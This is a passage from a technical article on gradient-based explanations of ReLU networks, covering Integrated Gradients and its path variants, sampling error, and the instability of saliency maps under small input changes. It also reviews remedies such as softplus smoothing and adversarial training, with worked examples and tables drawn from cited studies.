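income: 20 × (1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1) = 13.33

The Integrated Gradients attributions for age and income add up to 2, the true change in the approval score. Multiplying the gradient at the endpoint by the changes in age and income gives −17 and 20, which add up to 3. The neuron's weighted sum rises by 3, but the first third of that rise doesn't change the score because the ReLU outputs zero until the sum is positive.

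Averaging also softens the effect of a breakpoint near the input. For a 24-year-old on this line, the neuron has only just switched on. The plain gradient is already (−1.7, 1), while Integrated Gradients gives −1.13 for age and 1.33 for income. As the input moves back towards the breakpoint, these scores shrink gradually to zero, while the plain gradient stays the same until it drops abruptly at the breakpoint.

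With an all-zero baseline, this softening depends on the network's biases. Without biases, scaling an input by a positive factor never switches a neuron on or off, so the whole path from the baseline to the input lies in one linear region. Integrated Gradients then equals gradient times input and jumps wherever that method does.

The line can also run along a boundary instead of crossing it. For positive inputs, a network can compute the larger of x₁ and x₂ as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the input to the ReLU is always 0, which is its switching point. Standard software uses a derivative of 0 there, so x₂ gets the full score of 1 and x₁ gets 0. A network that computes x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁) has the same outputs, but the two scores are swapped. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical scores for networks that compute the same function, so their requirement can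 fail on a boundary. An edge-detecting neuron without a bias would also be at its switching point wherever neighbouring pixels have the same colour. Most trained networks have biases, so the problem is probably uncommon.

### Sampling error

Most users approximate the integral by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points are usually enough. They advise users to check whether the scores roughly add up to the change in output, and to add points if they don't.

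In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared this procedure with the exact integral on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, using a black baseline. The second column of the table gives the average relative error with the number of points that passes the check. The last two columns give the average number of points that brought the error below 5%. The usual rule, the left sum, includes the baseline but not the image, while the trapezoidal rule includes both at half the weight of the other points.

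| Network | Error at the usual number of points | Gradients in the exact integral | Points for 5% error, left sum | Points for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

The check misses these errors because it tests only the sum of the attributions. If the error in the sampled gradients is perpendicular to the line, the resulting errors in the individual pixels' attributions cancel in the sum.

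Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoidal rule, which reduced the number of points per image by 20 to 40% on average, although it was worse for some images. They also suggest first computing exact integrals on a test set to find how many points a given network needs. Their averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points, so they understate how many points the hardest images need.

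On the medium network, 92 points fall in at most 3% of the regions on the line and still bring the error below 5%, so most individual breakpoints hardly affect the result. More computation can solve the practical problem of sampling error.

### The images between black and the photograph

Even an exact integral adds up gradients from the wrong inputs if the path runs through unrealistic images. Halfway from black to a photograph, every pixel has half its brightness, and the image may still look like an underexposed photograph. At 1% of the way, no pixel is more than three brightness steps above black. A classifier was probably never trained on such an input, so the training data didn't determine its gradient there.

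The dark part of the line can contribute most to the attributions. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) plots how fast the output changes along the line for one photograph. The rate is close to zero beyond 30% of the original brightness, so nearly all of the change that the method divides among the pixels happens in images darker than that.

The gradient itself remained large on the rest of the line. At each point, a pixel's contribution is its derivative times its change in brightness, and the contributions of all pixels add up to the change in output. If the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the line, large positive and negative contributions cancel in this sum but still appear in the individual pixels' scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the line tend to be correlated, so each pixel's contributions are less likely to average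 out along it.

Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar concern about Shapley–Shubik attribution, a rival method that switches features from their baseline values to their final values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. They speculated that some of the inputs that mix baseline and final values would be so unlike the training data that they could distort the scores. The same concern applies to the straight-line path that Integrated Gradients uses.

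A black baseline has another drawback, unrelated to breakpoints. A black pixel in the photograph has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its score is zero however much the network depends on it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a picture of black jets in which Integrated Gradients gives the jets almost no importance.

### Why the choice of path matters

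Any path from the baseline to the input gives a complete set of scores. The next table shows three paths for the approval score in the loan example.

| Path | Age | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and income change together (straight line) | −11.33 | 13.33 | 2 |
| Age changes first, then income | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Income changes first, then age | −17 | 19 | 2 |

If age changes first, the neuron is off throughout that change, so age gets no score. If income changes first, the neuron is on throughout the change in age.

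Without the ReLU, the score would be −1.7·age + income + 3, and every path would attribute −17 to age and 20 to income. Two paths with the same endpoints always give the same attributions if they stay within one linear region, so path methods can give different attributions for a ReLU network's raw scores only when a path crosses a region boundary.

If training left part of the gradient undetermined, changing the path may not remove that part from the scores. For example, if two features are always equal in the data, the linear function 51x₁ − 49x₂ gives the same outputs on the data as x₁ + x₂. Every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives it scores of 51 and −49, including paths that never leave the data manifold.

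The usual argument for the straight line is symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only fixed path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Sarpong and Commey note that several other sets of axioms also lead to the straight line, but that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. None of these axioms requires the inputs on the path to be realistic.

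### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues use the network's gradients to determine the path. At each step, their method computes the gradient and finds the pixels that have not yet reached their final brightness. It then moves only the 10% of these pixels with the smallest derivatives. It moves pixels with large derivatives later, when their derivatives may have fallen.

The resulting path can deviate far from the straight line. To limit this, the method can use anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through.

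The table shows how well the scores matched the image areas that people had marked as relevant. A perfect match would score 1, and chance would score 0.5. The retina scans come from a test that used 165 images and a network that detects diabetic eye disease.

| Method | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images (ResNet) | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
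| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, the guided path did worse than an edge detector on the retina scans. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) warn in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* that such a path may enter regions with adversarial examples. The edge detector doesn't use the network, yet it beat Integrated Gradients on Open Images, so this measure reflects how well a method finds objects more than how well it explains a classifier.

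Another test by Kapishnikov and colleagues needs no human annotations. They followed a path from an image through two random points and back to the image. Because the path ends where it began, they argue that every pixel's total score should be zero. The mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times lower for the guided method than for the straight line, depending on the network. Both methods would give zero inside a single linear region, so for a ReLU network's raw score this test measures the effect of region boundaries. But it also favours methods that produce small scores, and the guided method is designed to avoid large derivatives.

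Later results are less favourable to Guided Integrated Gradients. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares it with other methods on six ImageNet classifiers, using three tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores. Guided Integrated Gradients did worse than the straight-line path in 16 of the 18 comparisons. It was also about 20 times slower per step, because each step depends on the previous one and so the steps cannot be computed in parallel.

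### Paths along a manifold

To address the unrealistic inputs, Zaher and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, which turns images into short vectors and back. Any path through the space of vectors produces a sequence of generated images. They choose a geodesic, the path along which the generated images change as little as possible in total, and integrate the classifier's gradient over those images.

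On photographs of pets, this reduced the largest change in the scores under small changes to the input from 0.87 to 0.17. Infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the effect of larger changes, fell from 7.65 to 1.86. Averaging ordinary Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the image gave 0.42 and 4.30 on these two measures. The results on photographs of flowers were similar.

There are two reasons for caution. Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the results may not carry over to a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. They also added plain black and white images to the autoencoder's training data so that the path could start at a black baseline. But the training data has no images between a black image and a picture of a pet, so the path between them depends on how the autoencoder interpolates.

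*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a different variant, which keeps the scores close to the manifold by picking a baseline for which the explanation lines up with the manifold's tangent space.

Salek and Enguehard also use geodesics, but they measure a path's length by the total amount the classifier's output rises and falls along it, rather than by the change in the image. Moving through a region where the output is flat adds no length. A geodesic under this measure need not stay near the data.

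The problem appears in a small ReLU network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. The network's output is nearly constant except at the boundary between the groups, where it changes steeply. For some points, the straight line from the baseline runs mostly through this steep zone. Their attribution scores differ sharply from those of other points in the same crescent, although the outputs are almost equal. The geodesic path gives similar scores to all points well away from the boundary.

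Salek and Enguehard argue that scores should not cancel, meaning that their absolute values should add up to the absolute change in the output. The straight line in the loan example fails this test, because 11.33 + 13.33 = 24.67 (before rounding) and the output changes by only 2. They state that a path meets the requirement if and only if it is a geodesic in their sense. This cannot be true for every function. If the ReLU is removed from the approval score, every path gives scores of −17 and 20 while the output changes by 3, so no path meets the requirement. The requirement itself is also questionable, because the path on which age changes first meets it with scores of 0 and 2, and these scores don't show that age counts against the applicant in this network.

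### Changing the weights and keeping the path

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* keeps the straight line and changes how each step's change in output is divided among the pixels. If gᵢ is the derivative for pixel i, the pixel's share is

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / (exp(g₁²/τ) + … + exp(g_N²/τ))

The shares add up to 1, so the scores are still complete. A small value of the parameter τ gives most of the change to the few pixels with the largest derivatives, and a large value spreads it almost evenly across all pixels. The paper recommends τ = 3.

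Across eleven models, the scores were on average about 47 times more stable than the next-best method's, and they located the object about 24% better. On the ImageNet tests that add or remove pixels, they were only 0.44% better on average. The method takes about 25% longer per step than Integrated Gradients.

The formula makes part of the gain in stability almost automatic. With τ = 3, a pixel with a derivative of 0.1 gets a score only 0.3% higher than a pixel with a derivative of zero. If most derivatives are small, the map is nearly uniform, so it hardly changes when the image does. The size of the gain also depends on how stability is measured. On a ResNet101, the largest absolute change in the scores was about 8,000 times smaller than for Integrated Gradients, but a measure that takes the size of the scores into account improved by a factor of 28.

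In the loan example, the method gives age a score of 1.30 and income 0.70. Age gets the larger score because its derivative is larger in magnitude. The score is positive, even though a higher age lowers the approval score, because squaring removes the sign. An appendix covers a signed version. A third feature that the network ignored would get 0.40, since exp(0) is 1, not 0. Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms rule this out by requiring a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. The method is therefore better suited to showing where in an image a classifier is sensitive than to explaining a decision feature by feature.

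### Interactions between features

Integrated Gradients gives each feature a single score, which can hide how features work together. Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is on, and 0 otherwise. If the baseline has both features off, turning both on leaves the output at 0, and Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of zero, the same as if neither had changed.

Integrated Hessians, the method that *Explaining Explanations* proposes, applies Integrated Gradients to its own scores to measure how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. For two different features, the result is

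Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

where α and β are both fractions of the way along a line. In the example with two features, it finds a negative interaction that cancels their separate positive effects.

In a ReLU network, the second derivatives in this formula are spikes at the region boundaries. A program that samples points on the line almost never lands on one, so it reports no interactions. For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the only spike is halfway along the line. Integrating over it gives an interaction of ln(2)/4 ≈ 0.173, while sampling gives 0.

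This is why *Explaining Explanations* replaces ReLU with softplus, which spreads each spike over a range that the samples can fall in. In this example, softplus with sharpness 10 gives about 0.169, close to the exact value. The sharpness is written β elsewhere, but it is unrelated to the β in the integral.

A sharper softplus stays closer to the original network but needs more sample points. For a single softplus neuron, the paper proves an upper limit on the number of points needed. This limit grows with the square of the sharpness, so making the softplus ten times sharper raises it a hundredfold.

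ReLU networks do have interactions, and softplus is needed only because the interactions are estimated by sampling. A breakpoint at a fraction t of the way along the line contributes an amount proportional to −t·ln(t) and to the size of the gradient jump. ExactLine finds every breakpoint on the line, so for networks small enough for it, one could compute the original network's interactions exactly by adding up these contributions.

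## Small input changes that alter the explanation but not the prediction

Sensor noise or a deliberate alteration can move an image across region boundaries without visibly changing it. The predicted class and its score stay almost the same because the network's output is continuous, but the input gradient can jump at these boundaries, so the saliency map can change completely.

### Why continuity protects only the output

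If K is the network's steepest slope, a step of length ε changes the output by at most K·ε. But if the step crosses the boundary where neuron j switches on or off, the gradient changes by sⱼ·∇zⱼ, however short the step is.

A gradient-based explanation can change even when the output stays exactly the same. The network x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) computes the larger of its two inputs, so it outputs 1.001 at both (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001). These points are 0.0014 apart, on opposite sides of the boundary x₁ = x₂. The gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second, so the explanation moves all its weight from x₁ to x₂.

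Images offer far more directions for such steps. Within a linear region, moving perpendicular to the gradient leaves the output unchanged, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,527 independent directions perpendicular to the gradient. However, a step can change the gradient only if it crosses the region's boundary.

### Experiments from 2017 to 2019

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou called an image's explanation fragile if a visually indistinguishable image with the same predicted label can have a substantially different explanation. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference image.

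Random noise that raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 brightness steps out of 255 was enough to disturb the maps. On average, the maps with and without noise shared less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, compared with about 2% for two unrelated maps. However, according to an appendix, random noise did not substantially change a map's overall shape, so much of the lost overlap was probably due to speckle moving within the same areas.

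Changes chosen to alter the map had a much larger effect. In one photograph, the highlighted area moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, but the network still predicted "trailer truck". Of the three methods, Integrated Gradients produced the maps that were hardest to alter.

These steps are long compared with linear regions. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 brightness steps moves it about 12 units, more than 2,000 times the distance from CIFAR-10 images at which Humayun and colleagues found boundaries. The changes in the maps probably add up over many boundaries.

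Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to the number of inputs. Their simplest model is a single smooth neuron, g(w·x). A small change δ in the input changes every feature's score by the same relative amount:

(w·δ)·g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If each input can change by at most ε, w·δ can reach ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For weights of similar size and a fixed total length, this maximum grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about seven times larger for a 224 by 224 colour image than for a CIFAR-10 image. Their CIFAR-10 maps were indeed more stable, but the one-neuron model cannot produce the effect they measured. In that model every score changes by the same factor, so the map only becomes brighter or darker, and rescaling each map to a total of 1, as they did, removes that change. Moving the highlighted area requires at least two neurons with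 different weights. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses the same model to show that stability depends on the activation function's curvature and the size of the weights, so its result has the same limitation.

Explanations can be unstable for reasons other than breakpoints. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added slight noise to MNIST digits, which barely changed the predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably. LIME's explanations changed most. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, without using gradients, and the paper attributes the larger changes to LIME scoring a few large patches instead of single pixels.

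Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed images slightly to make their saliency maps resemble a chosen picture. They gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat, and made another image's map spell out a sentence. They tested 100 ImageNet images with each of six methods, including plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The classification never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. Results were similar for four architectures.

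The gradient-jump formula may explain why so many different pictures are possible. Crossing each boundary adds or removes a multiple of one fixed picture, ∇zⱼ, so a step that crosses many boundaries can combine many such pictures.

### A bound from curvature and path length

Dombrowski and colleagues explain their results through the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it can turn quickly only where the surface bends sharply. To measure the turning, they rescale the gradient to length 1:

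n(x) = ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖

For two inputs p and q on the same surface, they prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ·d(p, q) ≤ β·C·d(p, q)

Here d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface. The curvature λ is the fastest rate at which n turns per unit of length, and C depends on the weights. The theorem covers softplus networks with parameter β. Softplus has a second derivative of at most β/4, which limits the second derivatives of the whole network to β times a product of weight norms. Dividing this limit by the length of the gradient gives a limit on the curvature, and multiplying that by the path length gives a limit on the change in n.

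With softplus in place of ReLU, the two-input example illustrates the bound. The points (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001) still have equal outputs, and the largest curvature is β/√2.

| β | Limit from curvature | Actual change in n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 1.41 |
| ReLU | none | 1.41 |

Two vectors of length 1 cannot differ by more than 2, so a limit above 2 gives no information. For deep networks, the constant C usually makes the limit that large. With ten layers whose weight norms are all 10, one term in C is 10²⁰ before division by the gradient's smallest length. The theorem shows that low curvature guarantees a stable explanation, but not that high curvature makes one unstable. It also explains why a short distance between two images is not enough for stability, since the path between them along a folded surface can be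 much longer than the straight line.

### Softplus only for the explanation

Because the limit is proportional to β, Dombrowski and colleagues propose using the trained ReLU network for predictions and replacing ReLU with softplus, with β around 1, only when computing the explanation. As they lowered β, the maps of manipulated images returned to the original maps. The smoothed explanations were also harder to manipulate directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

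For a single neuron with weight vector w, replacing ReLU with softplus gives the same gradient as averaging the ReLU gradient over noisy inputs, if the noise along w has a particular bell-shaped distribution. In deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues found only that the two methods produce similar-looking explanation maps.

The smoothed map describes a different network, and the difference can be large. Mehrpanah et al. (2026) replaced ReLU in networks already trained on Imagenette, a ten-class dataset, then measured accuracy and the largest change they could find in the gradient's direction. The scale for this change runs from 0 to about 2.

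| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in direction before | Change in direction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 77% | 10% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| ViT with ReLU | 67% | 59% | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The altered ResNet50 had a perfectly stable gradient but classified no better than chance. Under the 2019 proposal, users would not notice a loss of accuracy, because the original network would still make the predictions. The loss probably occurs because softplus lies above ReLU everywhere, so each layer outputs values that the next layer did not receive in training. A larger β would reduce both the accuracy loss and the protection.

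*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) argues that defences of this kind improve stability in experiments but do not guarantee it. Its method produces maps that provably stay the same under any input change up to a stated length.

### Whether the change can be arbitrarily large

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey state that a small change to the input can shift a gradient-based explanation of a ReLU network by at least C, "where C can be made arbitrarily large". They cite the experiments from 2017 and 2019 but give no proof.

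The statement is false for the plain gradient of a fixed network. The network has finitely many linear regions and therefore finitely many gradients, so there is a largest difference between any two of them. That difference is at most twice the product of the layers' weight norms.

The statement becomes true if the network is allowed to vary. The network k·max(x₁, x₂) has equal outputs at (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001), and its gradients there differ by 1.41k, which grows without limit as k does. However, increasing k only changes the units of the output. If the gradients are rescaled to length 1, they differ by 1.41 for every k.

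With gradient times input, which the survey also lists, the difference between two nearby inputs' explanations can grow without limit even in a fixed network, if the inputs have no upper limit. For max(x₁, x₂), the maps at (t + 0.001, t) and (t, t + 0.001) are (t + 0.001, 0) and (0, t + 0.001), and their difference grows in proportion to t. This could matter for incomes or prices, but not for pixel values between 0 and 1.

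Ghorbani and colleagues rescale each map to a total of 1, and the theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues concerns gradients of length 1, so neither work claims that the explanation can change by an unlimited amount. In the 2019 paper, "arbitrary" means that the map can be given any chosen appearance.

### Measurements from 2026

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how far the gradient turned on a scale where 1.41 is a right angle and 2 is a complete reversal. The ResNet50's average of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and the ViT's 0.11 to about 6 degrees. Both networks used ReLU, so the activation function alone does not determine how fragile the gradient is. The ResNet50's score also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

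These figures may understate the worst case. The search used the gradient of a log-probability, which varies smoothly within a linear region because of the softmax, and followed the second derivatives to find the most damaging change. Kinks contribute nothing to the second derivatives inside a region, so although the search could cross region boundaries, nothing in those derivatives directed it toward them.

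*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* instead measured the effect of random changes. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, it recorded the largest change in the map across 50 alterations of up to 0.1 per pixel value. The relative measure divides the proportional change in the map by the proportional change in the image, so a value of 30 means a 1% change in the image altered the map by 30%.

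| Network | Integrated Gradients, absolute | SmoothGrad, absolute | Integrated Gradients, relative | SmoothGrad, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687 | 0.139 | 30.3 | 102.3 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468 | 0.045 | 20.6 | 12.5 |
| DeiT3 (a transformer) | 0.641 | 0.038 | 42.1 | 40.3 |

SmoothGrad was far more stable than Integrated Gradients on all three networks by the absolute measure, but about three times less stable on the ResNet101 by the relative measure. Its apparent advantage therefore comes partly from its smaller scores.

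The two transformers normally use GELU, which has no kinks, yet for Integrated Gradients one has a higher relative value than the ResNet101 and the other has a lower one. Smooth activation functions do not ensure stable explanations. However, both methods average over many inputs, which hides much of the effect of individual kinks. Comparing plain gradients would test that effect more directly, but the paper does not do this.

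### Whether an unstable explanation is wrong

A saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes in its input, both before and after the image is altered, and Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude from their experiments that such maps are wrong. On this view, the fragility is a property of the network, and an explanation that hid it would be less accurate.

The network that outputs the larger of two inputs partly supports this view. Both gradients are correct, but each holds only within about 0.0007 of its input, and neither map shows that limit. A reader of the map at (1.001, 1) could wrongly conclude that x₂ is irrelevant, although x₂ determines the output once x₁ falls by more than 0.001.

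That is a serious defect for many uses. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the map for an indistinguishable scan with the same diagnosis highlights different tissue, the doctor cannot rely on either map. The doctor wants to know what supports the diagnosis, but the gradient describes the slope of the score, which can change while the diagnosis stays the same. The doctor can also learn little from an accurate slope about how the network treats realistic images. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that two models can behave identically on the data and still have very different gradients in directions that lead off the data manifold.

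Users sometimes need an explanation to change suddenly. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, study explanations meant to help people change a decision. They call an explanation recourse sensitive if it points towards a limited change that would give the person a satisfactory outcome, whenever such a change exists. They prove that for some continuous models, no explanation can be both recourse sensitive and continuous.

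The two-neuron network max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which computes the absolute value of x, shows how continuity can conflict with giving an applicant useful directions. If an applicant needs an output of at least 1 and can change x by at most 1, only an increase works at x = 0.2, and only a decrease works at x = −0.2. The explanation must therefore be positive at 0.2 and negative at −0.2, so a continuous explanation has to be zero somewhere in between. But an applicant at x = 0 can succeed by moving in either direction, so the explanation should be non-zero there. The plain gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero and has the correct sign on both sides. SmoothGrad changes gradually and is zero at x = 0.

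The failure in this example is mild, since SmoothGrad is uninformative at only one input. The theorem shows that a good explanation need not be continuous, but it doesn't show that the jumps in image classifiers are useful in this way. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning several explanations where one is not enough, which would let the applicant at zero see both options.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the explanation method's instability from the network's. They argue that stability tests are based on the false assumption that two images that look similar to people are also similar to the network. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the images altered with random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value, and 85% of those altered with noise of at most 0.06. They therefore compare explanation maps only between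 images that are close together and have similar scores for the predicted class. To produce such images, they train a small image generator for each picture.

They then ranked explanation methods by stability on well-trained and badly trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. Under an older measure, the ranking depended on the network. Integrated Gradients came last on the CIFAR-10 network with 83.9% accuracy but fourth on the one with 56.9%. Under the new measure, the ranking stayed the same. Even so, the new measure may not separate the method's stability from the network's, because it compares raw scores, and a method that always produces small scores will always rank well. Similar outputs also don't guarantee similar gradients. The points (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001) have identical outputs, but the plain gradient differs between them because the network's slope does.

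Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, the correlation between the total score of a random set of pixels and the drop in output when a neutral value replaces them. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had low stability and higher fidelity. They ask whether stability comes at the expense of fidelity. But on MNIST, the fidelity test favors some methods. The neutral value is black, so replacing a pixel that is already black changes nothing. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and gradient times input give such pixels a score of zero because they multiply by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad does not multiply by this value, which may explain part of its low fidelity, rather than the smoothing.

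## Ways to reduce the effect, and what each costs

A remedy for noisy or unstable gradient maps can change the network, the backward pass that computes the map, or only what the user sees. Retraining, as in the softplus experiments, produces a new network, so the map no longer explains the original. SmoothGrad and softplus applied only at explanation time leave the original network's predictions unchanged, but the resulting map describes a smoothed version of that network.

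### Training for wide linear regions

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, trained ReLU networks to keep region boundaries away from the data. For an input x and a neuron j, they compute

|zⱼ(x)| / ‖∇zⱼ(x)‖

which is the distance to the neuron's boundary if that boundary stays flat. A deep neuron's boundary may bend farther out, but the smallest value over all neurons is exact, because nothing bends before the first boundary. Within that distance of x, the gradient cannot change.

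Maximising this smallest distance directly works poorly, because only one neuron per image gets a training signal. Lee and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss, averaged over neurons:

‖∇zⱼ‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |zⱼ|)

The term with C pushes the absolute value of each pre-activation, |zⱼ|, to at least 1, and the squared-gradient term keeps the gradient of zⱼ small. If |zⱼ| is at least 1 and its gradient has length 10, the boundary is at least 0.1 away.

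The table shows the results for a small fully connected network on MNIST. The last column gives the number of linear regions that contain the 10,000 test images.

| Training | Accuracy | Median distance to the nearest boundary | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| Penalty with C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| Penalty with C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one brightness step moves the image 0.0039 units. This is more than six times the ordinary network's median distance, but well within the distances of the penalised networks. Changing all 784 pixels by one step moves the image 0.11 units, which is too far to stay within a typical region of any of the three networks.

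Wide regions also make explanations less specific. In the network with 97% accuracy, some images of a 1 shared a region with images of a 7, so they had identical gradient maps for any given class.

The exact penalty made each training step about 21 times slower. Estimating the gradient lengths from three randomly chosen pixels reduced the slowdown to 2.3 times and gave similar accuracy and distances.

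The gain was much smaller on large photographs. For an 18-layer ResNet trained on Caltech-256, which has 256 classes, the penalty left accuracy at about 81%. Computing the distances would have taken too long, so Lee and colleagues searched a small neighbourhood of each image for the largest gradient change. The median of these changes fell by only 6%. They did not divide the changes by the size of the gradient, so smaller gradients could account for part of the fall.

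### Moving boundaries towards the data

Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, instead pull boundaries towards the data by penalising large pre-activations early in training, then phase out the penalty. They aim to improve learning rather than explanations.

In networks with two inputs, where every region can be counted exactly, the penalty increased the number of regions. On ImageNet, four architectures learned faster with the penalty in the early epochs and reached similar or slightly higher final accuracy.

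This suggests that boundaries near the data help a network learn, so pushing them away might slow training. But the evidence is weak. One of the four architectures, a vision transformer with a smooth activation function, has no linear regions, yet it benefited in the same way. Wei and colleagues do not attribute the transformer's gain to regions, and they did not count regions in the ImageNet networks.

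### Low-curvature training

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* makes the bends gentler instead of moving them. Softplus with a small β has low curvature, but it maps zero to ln(2)/β, and applying it n times in a row maps zero to ln(n + 1)/β. With β = 0.1 and ten applications, the result is about 24.

The paper therefore subtracts the offset:

centred softplus(z) = (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)) − ln(2)/β

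This function outputs 0 for an input of 0, however many times the network applies it. As β approaches zero, the function approaches the line z/2, whereas the output of ordinary softplus grows without limit.

A network that uses centred softplus has to be trained with it from the start. Swapping it into a network already trained with ReLU is not safe, because the centred version lies about 0.69/β below ReLU for large positive z. Training must also keep the weights from growing, which would undo the smoothing. At the extreme of β = 0, the whole network is linear and has the same map for every image.

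### Adversarial training and decision boundaries

Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training image that raises the error most, then trains the network on the altered image. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) give a geometric reason why the resulting networks have clearer maps ("normal" in the title means perpendicular).

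In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it shows the most direct way to change the prediction. In a ReLU network, this is guaranteed only if the decision boundary passes through the linear region that contains the image. Otherwise, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary the network would have if the region's affine function continued beyond the region, and there may be no actual boundary there.

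Let x′ be the point on the decision boundary nearest to the image x. Suppose that, at least as far out as x′, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most λ per unit of distance. Then

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ λ·‖x − x′‖

so a small λ means that the map at x is close to the perpendicular at x′. If the gradient changes by J at a region boundary a distance d away, λ must be at least J/d. Large jumps close to the image therefore make the bound useless. Adversarial training also moves the decision boundary farther away, which raises the right-hand side, so the bound tightens only if λ falls by a larger factor.

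For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that the average difference between the two gradients was 8.48 after ordinary training and 0.41 after adversarial training with input changes of length up to 3. This drop probably overstates the improvement in alignment, because robust networks tend to have smaller gradients and the measure does not correct for gradient size. The experiments also use only the predicted class's gradient, although with more than two classes the perpendicular to the decision boundary is the difference between two classes' gradients.

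Their other proposal, which requires no retraining, computes Integrated Gradients with the nearest adversarial example as the baseline instead of a fixed image. The table gives the share of the attribution that falls inside a box around the object.

| Method | Ordinary ResNet50 | Robust ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the nearest decision boundary | 0.47 | 0.60 |
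| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients from the nearest decision boundary | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Robust training improved every method in the table. But the gradient at the decision boundary located the object no better than the plain gradient, so alignment with the nearest boundary cannot fully explain the clearer maps. Wang and colleagues suggest that a good explanation has to combine several boundaries. Finding the exact nearest boundary is intractable, so they run several attack algorithms and use the closest example found.

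### Soft gates in the backward pass

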